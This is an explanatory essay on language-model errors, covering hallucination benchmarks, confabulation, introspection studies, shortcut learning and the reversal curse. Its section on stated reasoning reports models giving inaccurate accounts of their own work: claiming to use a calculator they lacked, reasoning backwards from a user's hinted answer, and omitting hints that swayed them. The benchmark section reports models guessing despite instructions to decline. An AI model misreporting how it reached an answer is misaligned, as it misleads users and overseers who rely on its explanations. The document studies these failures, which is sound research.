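Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school and university entrance exams. Unlike most earlier tests of hallucination, Kalai and colleagues' proposal states the confidence threshold in the question. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model will do well under one penalty and badly under another, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. If it is stated, the best policy under any penalty is to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise decline. Testers can check whether a model follows this policy by changing the threshold and seeing how the model's right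 and wrong answers change.

The mathematics of this incentive is simple and certain, but it does not measure how much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing high scores rather than from the model's inability to recognise what it does not know.

### Measuring knowledge and willingness to answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has built a test that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, medicine and software. The models had no access to search. They were told to answer only if they were confident, and that declining was better than giving a wrong answer.

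The test reports two rates. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that it does not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A net score combines knowledge and caution. It is the percentage of questions the model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so there is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and no penalty for declining to answer.

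The table shows three models from the 2025 study. The shares of wrong answers, and the net scores, follow from the two published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same number of questions correctly but differed in how often they guessed. Haiku answered far fewer correctly and guessed far less. GPT-5's result also shows that instructing a model to decline when unsure is not enough to prevent guessing. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

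The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy, so the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In December 2026, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12 per cent. It got 21 per cent of the questions less than fully right, so its hallucination rate was roughly 12/21, or 57 per cent. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights, was third at 8 per cent.

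A small model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. If a model got 5 per cent of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 8 per cent, it would answer 7.6 per cent wrongly. It would rarely mislead anyone, but most of its answers would be wrong.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon's hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent was the lowest among models that got at least 45 per cent of the questions right. Carbon therefore gave wrong answers to at most 2.3 per cent of all questions, compared with Fable's 12 per cent. This suggests that a model can know a lot and still give very few false answers, and that the high rates of 2025 were not an unavoidable result of broad knowledge. It does not establish that better grading caused the improvement.

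Which model is preferable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If Carbon's accuracy were exactly 45 per cent, it would overtake Fable once that penalty exceeded about 3.5 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 78 per cent. If its accuracy were higher, it would overtake Fable at a lower penalty.

The hallucination rate is also easy to misread, because it can rise even when a model makes no additional mistakes. If Fable learned the answers to a third of the questions that it now declines or gets partly right, and nothing else changed, its hallucination rate would rise from 57 to 67 per cent because the denominator would contain fewer questions.

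A high rate also does not prove that a model is unaware of its own uncertainty. A model could answer 91 questions out of 100, be 87 per cent sure of each answer, and decline the other nine. If its confidence were perfectly calibrated, it would get about 79 right and 12 wrong, the same as Fable, and each answer would have been worth giving at a penalty of 1. To find out whether a model can recognise its likely errors, testers would need its confidence in each answer, or its results at several stated thresholds.

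### Invented explanations in people

People also fill gaps in what they know about themselves. Some patients with brain damage produce false memories without meaning to deceive, which neurologists call confabulation. It is common in Korsakoff syndrome, which results from a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may say that he spent yesterday at the office.

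Some of these patients seem to confabulate because they have trouble telling which memories apply to the present, not because they are filling gaps in memory. In 1996 the neurologist Armin Schnider and colleagues asked patients about people, places and things that do not exist. Those who confabulated spontaneously about their own lives were no more inclined to invent answers than other patients with memory loss. Many spontaneous confabulations contain real memories from the wrong period of the patient's life. A chatbot that invents a sport for an unfamiliar person is making a different kind of error.

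Split-brain patients are a closer comparison for a model that explains its own behaviour. Surgeons had cut the connection between the two hemispheres of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In an experiment in the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to the right. The patient then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. Asked why, the patient said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The patient gave this reason for the shovel immediately, although the hemisphere that controlled speech had not received the image of the snow.

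Healthy people do something similar. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in 1977 and added experiments of their own. In one, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

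Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by using general ideas about what causes what, instead of observing their own thinking. Their evidence was that people who only heard about an experiment often gave the same explanations as those who took part. Such explanations can be correct, but only when the general idea fits the case. Critics replied that one shopper could not be expected to notice an effect that appears only when researchers compare many shoppers. The experiments therefore show that people lack access to some causes of their choices, but do not rule out accurate reports about other mental states.

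### Stated reasoning in language models

The Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a similar case in arithmetic. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum as roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. In another task that used the same mechanism, the researchers replaced the last-digit features with those for 9 plus 9, and the last digit of the answer changed as expected.

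The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described the method in school textbooks, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign of carrying.

The model learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its sums were right, but it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the textbook method. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the calculation. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's account of human explanations, because the model gave the explanation that an outsider would have given. A question about how it got an answer is also a little ambiguous, and a model might respond as if asked to show how such a sum is done.

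An explanation that a model gives after its answer can be wrong without affecting the answer. When the model writes its reasoning before it answers, the later text depends on that reasoning, as the experiment with the kings of Nepal showed. But this reasoning can also misrepresent how the model reached its conclusion. The Anthropic researchers compared three cases.

In one case, a model had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem, and the steps it wrote matched its internal calculation. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no trace of a calculation, though their method could have missed one.

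The third case used the cosine problem again, but the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and reported 0.8 as the cosine. Weakening the features for the suggested answer or for division by 5 made the model less likely to report 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning led to those instead. Suggestions did not change its answer to the square root problem.

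These are individual examples, but such omissions were also common in a larger test from 2025. Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The design resembles the stocking experiment, since the researchers controlled an influence and checked whether the explanation included it. Like the shoppers, the models couldn't see what they would have chosen otherwise, but they did have the hint in front of them in words. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

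### Reports about internal states

Models may still be able to report some of what happens inside them. Testing this requires knowing a model's internal state independently of what it says. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) does this by inserting a known state, a method called concept injection. The experimenter first records how the model's internal activity differs when it processes a concept, such as text in capital letters. The experimenter then adds this difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asks whether the model notices an injected thought and what it is about.

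Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best setting. After the injection for capital letters, for example, it reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Success therefore depended on the internal state, but the model sometimes added details that nobody could check and that it may have made up.

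Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the split-brain studies. The experimenter inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", at the start of the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When the experimenter also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity earlier in the conversation, the model became more likely to say that the word was intentional, and it could confabulate a reason for choosing it. The model was apparently checking the word against a record of its earlier internal state, which is a real form of self-monitoring.

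Lindsey sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective. It must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. This dependence must be internal, which excludes a model that infers its state by reading its own strange output. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state itself, as when a person notices that they are thinking about bread, rather than just talking about bread because it is on their mind.

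Much later work concerns rival explanations of the injection result. An injected concept might make related words more likely, so that the model says "bread" without detecting the injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that this was not enough to explain its data. Under some prompts, the models' answers and intermediate states contained information about whether someone had injected a concept, and which one, a pattern that neither a general bias towards certain words nor random noise would produce.

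*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews two further objections. Morris and Plunkett point out that an intervention could cause a correct report by a path that bypasses the state being reported. They consider detection of an injected thought the best existing evidence against this, because a concept such as bread has no direct link to the idea that someone has tampered with one's mind. Lederman and Mahowald, who reproduced the effect in open models, examined the possibility that the injected concept makes the text in front of the model seem oddly improbable, and that the model then infers something is wrong from the text rather than by observing itself.

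*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tried to rule out explanations based on the visible text. It kept that text the same, changed the model's internal states at different positions, and measured the answers without interpreting free-form replies. The reports followed the internal changes, which supports the first three of Lindsey's conditions. The study argues that, before answering, the model also processes information about its state and regulates whether to express it. *Latent Introspection* is more cautious about the fourth condition. It proposes that the injected representation persists and that later layers read it when producing an answer, which requires no dedicated self-monitoring ability.

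As with stored facts, models may have more of this information than they normally report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained a direction and added it to the model's activity, which revealed that the model could detect injections substantially better than ordinary prompts had shown. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information.

Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how far results from injected concepts apply under natural conditions. Noticing a strong artificial signal is a different task from describing an ordinary calculation, such as the two routes Claude uses to add 36 and 59.

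## Why small changes to a task can break performance

Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly by two routes that differ from the textbook method. Other networks learn methods that work only under the conditions of their training, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for example by a metal token visible on the scans. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it fairly well while using little information about the patients' lungs.

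Ordinary testing doesn't reveal a shortcut, because engineers usually test a network on examples from the same collection as its training data, where the shortcut still works. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The stars were also larger. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, as most people would, or by size or location, and nothing in the data favoured shape. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer distinguished stars from moons.

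Animals take shortcuts too. In one maze experiment, researchers discovered that rats that seemed to have remarkable colour vision were telling the colours apart by the smell of the paint.

### A worked example

Suppose a network with two weights has to output 1 if a picture contains a cow and −1 if it doesn't. One input is 1 for a cow's shape and −1 otherwise. The other is 3 for a grassy background and −3 for any other. The background gets larger numbers because it fills most of the picture.

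If all the cows in training stand on grass and none of the other pictures contain grass, gradient descent from zero ends with weights of 0.1 for shape and 0.3 for background. The output for a cow on grass is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1, which is correct. For a cow on a beach it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.8, so the network misses the cow.

The similarity K from the update rule explains the result. K is 1 + 9 = 10 between two pictures of cows on grass, −1 + 9 = 8 between a cow on grass and an empty meadow, and 1 − 9 = −8 between a cow on grass and a cow on a beach. Each training step on a cow on grass therefore makes the network more likely to classify an empty meadow as a cow and less likely to recognize a cow on a beach.

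A network can also rely temporarily on a shortcut even when the intended feature is the better predictor. Suppose the background matches the answer in only 90 per cent of training pictures, while shape still matches it in all of them. The best weights are then 1 for shape and 0 for background. The table shows how the outputs change during training with a learning rate of 0.01 and one step per pass through the data.

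| Passes through the data | Output for cow on grass | Output for cow on beach |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.82 | −0.50 |
| 150 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

After 30 passes through the training pictures, the network gets 90 per cent of them right, and all its mistakes are on pictures with a misleading background. It needs more than 150 passes to recognise a cow on a beach.

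*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) defines a feature's availability as how easily a network can use it. In its experiments with pictures of birds against different backgrounds, the bird predicted the right answer 99 per cent of the time throughout. The more predictive the background became, the worse the networks did on pictures where bird and background disagreed. Changing how available the background was also affected accuracy, so this result passes the intervention test. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses K to measure a feature's availability by how closely it matches the patterns that the network learns fastest.

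### Sentence structure as a shortcut

Language models can rely on the grammar of a sentence as a cue to the answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 94 per cent of the facts correctly in their usual structure. When they put a fact into the structure of a different kind of fact, accuracy fell to 40 per cent. The smallest model, with 1 billion weights, had a similar drop, so a larger model did not reduce the problem.

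The models also gave the trained answer about 90 per cent of the time when the experimenters replaced key words with their opposites. With random words in the same grammatical structure, the largest model gave the trained answer only 13 per cent of the time, so structure alone was not enough to produce it reliably. Shaib and colleagues created the link between structure and subject themselves, so their main experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut but doesn't measure how often they do. They found signs of a similar pattern in GPT-4o when it judged whether messages were positive or negative.

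### Predicting hard tasks from the training objective

These examples depend on knowing which shortcut the training data allow. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) took a more general approach in *Embers of Autoregression*. They worked out which tasks should be difficult for a system that learns to predict internet text, then tested those predictions. Biologists reason similarly when they expect birds that hide thousands of seeds to have good spatial memory.

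One prediction was that models would do better at tasks that are common in internet text than at equally simple rare ones, because their training includes more examples of them. Another was that models would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer and that answer's probability should not matter. A third was that the probability of the input would matter too, but less.

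The reasoning behind the prediction about outputs uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Only one message fits a given ciphertext, so P(input | output) should be zero for all the others and P(output) should make no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely exact. Suppose its estimate of P(input | output) is 50 times as high for the true message as for a rival, but the rival is 200 times as common in ordinary text. The odds are then four to one in favour of the rival, by the same calculation that favoured "Smith" over "Smyth".

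Forum users often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, which is about 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The table shows some of GPT-4's results. Pig Latin is a children's game in which players move the start of each word to the end and add "ay". The improbable sentences in the decoding and reversal tests were jumbles of words.

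| Task | What changes | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare variant of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

These results pass the location test, because the researchers derived the difficult cases from the training objective before testing the models. They partly pass the content test, because the theory predicts that wrong answers will tend to be ordinary, fluent text, but doesn't predict the exact sentence. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. They mostly asked the models for an answer without written reasoning.

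### Ciphers and written reasoning

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words written in a shift cipher, working one letter at a time and writing down each step. Writing down the steps raised its average accuracy to 32 per cent, from almost zero at most shifts. GPT-4 still decoded common words more accurately (70 per cent) than nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw" (26 per cent).

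The same model was almost perfect at an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could carry out the procedure but did so unreliably with letters. Prabhakar and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again for shifts above 20, as if the model could also count forwards. They call this noisy reasoning. Suppose each one-letter move along the alphabet has a 0.5 per cent chance of going wrong. A seven-letter word with a shift of 3 needs 21 moves, and the model would get the word right 90 per cent of the time. A shift of 12 needs 84 moves, which would lower this to 66 per cent. A shift of 25 needs only 7 moves forwards, so the model would be right 97 per cent of the time.

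Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, even though that shift needs the most moves, 91. Practice on a common task can explain this jump, but noise cannot. GPT-4 thus combined a real procedure with memory of familiar cases and a bias toward probable words.

OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. How common the task was had mostly stopped affecting accuracy. The model scored 100 per cent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent at the rarer task of using the second letters, though it used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer task. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words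 that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at the rarer reverse order.

Later models narrowed the gap between shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 shifts. GPT-4o decoded about 80 per cent of the words. o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 98 per cent at its highest setting, so rare shifts cannot have caused it much trouble. However, the test used only probable words, so the results do not show whether improbable answers remained difficult.

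### Altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers also test for brittleness by changing a well-known problem and checking whether a model still solves it. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in a public set of school mathematics problems, and in some versions added an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, presumably because numbers in such problems usually matter. Irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

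Counterfactual tests change one of a task's rules. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where a column carries at nine. Earlier models did much worse in unusual bases than in base 10. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar result for arithmetic with newly invented symbols, in which models fell back on associations they had learned before.

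A drop in such tests is hard to interpret. New numbers may make the arithmetic harder. Base 9 is harder even for people who understand the rule. The clause about small kiwis is ambiguous, because a reader might reasonably think that a school exercise mentions them for a reason. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time will often score from 84 to 96 on different sets of 100 questions, so a drop of a few points between two sets may be due to chance.

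A model may also have seen the original problems in training, which would inflate its score on them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models scored higher on public mathematics tests than on equivalent private ones, and the difference was larger for models more likely to reproduce the public examples. A lower score on the private test is evidence of memorisation, but the model may still be able to solve most new problems. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) avoids this contamination by using shift ciphers, since anyone can generate unlimited new messages to encode.

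### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 easy questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three versions with changes that should not affect its difficulty, such as new names or a different layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the models should not have seen any of them in training. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

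The table gives results for five of the models. The last column is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

| Model | One answer right | Four out of four on one question | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
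| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try but passed an average of only 86 per cent of families. Much of this difference arises because one mistake in 16 answers fails the family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random, it would pass only 70 per cent of families. It passed 92 per cent because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

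Models from 2026 handle altered text well. On questions about mathematics and following procedures, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98 per cent of families of question variants. The best nine models passed 83 to 97 per cent of text-only families, but only 64 to 89 per cent of families with pictures. The variants were about as hard as the original questions.

Some models still answered the familiar version of a question instead of the version they were given. For example, a model might recite the original solution to a famous riddle whose key condition had changed. This error accounted for 8 per cent of wrong answers, or about 0.8 per cent of all answers. Most of the questions were not altered riddles, so the failure rate on altered riddles alone could be much higher.

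Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning hardly helped with vision. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning, the share of families it passed fell by only 3 points in vision, compared with 42 points in mathematics and procedures. Another AI model sorted the errors into these categories, and a second model assigned the same cause in 84 per cent of cases.

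The test overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it includes only questions that at least one of a panel of models from earlier in 2026 got wrong. People working without tools got 91 per cent of the original questions right, a figure that is slightly inflated because the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. Before this selection, people did best on vision, at 84 per cent, and worst on mathematics and procedures, at 76 per cent. The models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 83 per cent on vision and 98 per cent on mathematics.

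### What similarity explains

Similarity best explains the wrong answers to altered versions of familiar riddles. An altered riddle shares nearly all its words with the original, and the original is far more common. Zhang and colleagues found that common facts overshadow rare ones under these two conditions. The wrong answer is also predictable, since it is the textbook solution to the original riddle.

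Similarity could also explain some of the counting errors. In the formulas of Nurisso and colleagues, a system with broad similarity has more trouble as the number of items grows. About one in six failures in *Humanity's First Exam* involved objects that overlapped or were partly hidden, such as keys bunched on a ring. Such objects should be especially hard to keep apart. But *Humanity's First Exam* did not measure the models' representations, and a blurred or incomplete encoding of the picture would produce the same mistakes.

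Failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing another in the same family, which is harder to explain if networks simply treat similar questions alike. Among the twelve best models, when a model failed at all in a family, it usually had trouble with only one version and got the other three right on all six attempts. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and there were few failures on the other three.

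Questions that look alike to people may have quite different representations inside the models. This would defend the similarity account only if researchers could measure the difference before seeing the models' answers, because otherwise the account could fit almost any pattern of failures.

Some errors probably have little to do with similarity. Of 132 errors in simple text procedures, 111 came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one.

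### Can networks follow rules?

The argument over what similarity can do long predates language models. In the 1990s, Gary Marcus and Steven Pinker argued that people form the English past tense with two systems, one that relies on similarity to handle irregular verbs such as "sing" and "think", and one that applies a rule, adding "-ed" to any verb. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus recounts Pinker's example, "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". The verb is new and resembles few others, but English speakers have no trouble with its ending. Marcus and Pinker argued that a single network driven by similarity would fail on such outliers.

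In 1998 Marcus showed that an ordinary network trained to copy five-digit binary numbers fails on odd numbers if its training set contains only even ones, which end in 0. People who see the same examples readily copy odd numbers too. In a network with one layer, the update rule changes a weight only when its input is not zero. The last input is 0 in every training example, so the weights attached to it never change. When a 1 appears there, those weights still have their random starting values.

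One way to address this is to change the architecture. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, compared an ordinary network on this task with a convolutional one, which uses the same weights at every position. What the convolutional network learns about copying a 1 in the middle of a number therefore also applies at the end. It copied 100 per cent of the odd numbers correctly, while the ordinary network copied 12 per cent.

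Marcus could answer that the designers built the rule into the network by deciding which positions to treat alike. Mitchell and Bowers accept that their solution would be little more than a trick if it worked only on the first task. They therefore also adapted it to a task in which seven-month-old infants distinguish syllable patterns such as "ga ti ga" and "ga ti ti", even when the syllables are new to them. Shared weights solved that task as well. The result refutes the claim that networks can generalise only when new inputs share features with old ones, but it does not show that networks will discover the right symmetry for themselves. Transformers also use the same weights at every position, which is one reason Marcus's results for older networks may not apply to them.

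Larger models have seen so much text that few cases are really unfamiliar to them, but no training set can contain every multiplication problem. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that very large datasets still contain shortcuts. In an experiment by Shaib and colleagues, larger models relied on sentence structure about as much as smaller ones.

Marcus connects these failures to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that anyone who can understand how a relates to b should also understand how b relates to a. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often could not say who her son was. But it answered correctly when the fact was in the prompt, so it could evidently use the relation in both directions. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did equally well in both directions on multiple-choice questions, which also suggests a problem with retrieval more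 than with reasoning.

Written reasoning can make a model less brittle, because it lets the model break an unfamiliar problem into familiar steps. The improvement from GPT-4 to o3-mini on shift ciphers is good evidence for this. But a model can also take shortcuts within its reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small networks to calculate (a − b) × c in arithmetic that wraps around at 38, writing the value of a − b as an intermediate step. When c was 19, for example, the answer was 0 for every even value of a − b, so the exact value wasn't needed. The networks relied more on skipping the intermediate step when c offered such a clue.

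Tools can remove the noise altogether. A short program that takes the shift as a variable decodes all 25 shifts equally well, however improbable the message. McCoy and colleagues therefore suggested giving models a way to run code. Their suggestion partly concedes a point to Marcus, who has long recommended combining networks with systems that apply explicit rules. The network still has to decide when to use the tool, and *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning can associate a tool with irrelevant cues. Ilievski and colleagues also note that cognitive scientists originally proposed neural networks partly because symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules, were too brittle.

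AI's recent results in mathematics are the strongest evidence against Marcus's position. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Nobody had solved these problems, so the models could not have copied the solutions from their training data. A long proof also requires rules to hold exactly in situations no one has examined, so a system that could only imitate similar examples would be very unlikely to produce one. Marcus's claim that networks lack a good way to learn sufficiently general abstractions is therefore no longer tenable for AI systems that can reason at length and use tools.

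His narrower claim, that networks are less reliable when a case is unusual, is compatible with these proofs. Only one attempt at a proof has to succeed, because a checker can reject the failures. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, 500 independent attempts would produce at least one correct proof 99.3 per cent of the time. Someone who asks a chatbot to count the mugs in a photograph usually gets one answer and has no checker.

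## Keeping exact records outside the weights

A chatbot can have something like a checker for its factual answers if it can look the facts up. If many errors come from storing everything in one shared, compressed form, a separate store of exact records should reduce them. By the mid-1990s, brain researchers had proposed that mammals' memory is divided in this way.

### Two memory systems in the brain

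McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argue in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that one memory system could not both learn regularities and store individual episodes well. In their theory, the neocortex learns regularities slowly and stores them in overlapping representations. The hippocampus stores episodes quickly, then replays them to the neocortex, which changes a little each time.

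Much of the evidence comes from damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas. After surgery there, a patient known as H.M. could not remember new events or those of the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact. Patients with such damage can still learn what a set of items has in common. Rats showed no sign of remembering an experience if the damage came within a day of it, but later damage did much less harm. The extra days must have changed how the brain stored the memory, because fading alone would have weakened it. Recordings showed that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored did so again when it slept. In 1995 there was little direct evidence that this replay trains the neocortex.

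A simulation showed why the slow system needs replay. McClelland and colleagues took a network that knew about several plants and animals and taught it that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When trained on penguins alone, the network learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about other birds suffered most, while those about fish improved slightly because fish can do everything a penguin can. Mixing the penguin facts with the old ones slowed learning but did almost no damage to what the network already knew.

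Reducing the overlap between representations would also prevent the damage, but then learning about robins would no longer help with sparrows. The hippocampus can tolerate low overlap because its role is to store episodes separately. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, note that far fewer of its cells are active at once than in the neocortex. Two memories that each activate a random half of the cells share about half of their active cells, while two that each activate a random 2 per cent share only about one in fifty.

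### The reversal curse

GPT-4's trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" often cannot get from B back to A. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model named the right person 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name. For other invented people, whose names came first in the training sentences, the description made the right name no more likely than a random one.

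Rewording each fact in 30 ways did not help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders.

The associative memory from the experiment with invented cities behaves the same way. To store "A is B", it adds u_B k_Aᵀ to its weights. Looking up A returns u_B, the right answer. Looking up B returns

u_B × (k_A · k_B)

which is a fainter copy of B and contains nothing about A. The cause here is too little sharing between two questions, whereas the penguin lesson did harm because there was too much.

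In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared fine-tuning a model on invented facts with putting the same facts in its prompt. With all the facts in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered questions that reversed them almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on the facts, it got almost none right, because it always chose a name that had been an answer in training. They then had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the facts. When they added these to the training data, fine-tuning worked about as well as having the facts in the prompt.

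Changes to the training method can help too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversals. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80 per cent of reversed questions right on a task where Llama got none. A model can therefore learn reversible facts in its weights with suitable training.

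### Learning for one use and needing another

In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure of latent learning, which means picking up information that is useless now but may be useful later. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will walk past food and water in a maze, but later go straight to them when it needs them. On this account, training a network on an experience mainly improves its performance on the task it had at the time, and the network cannot use the same information in other ways unless it can consult the original experience.

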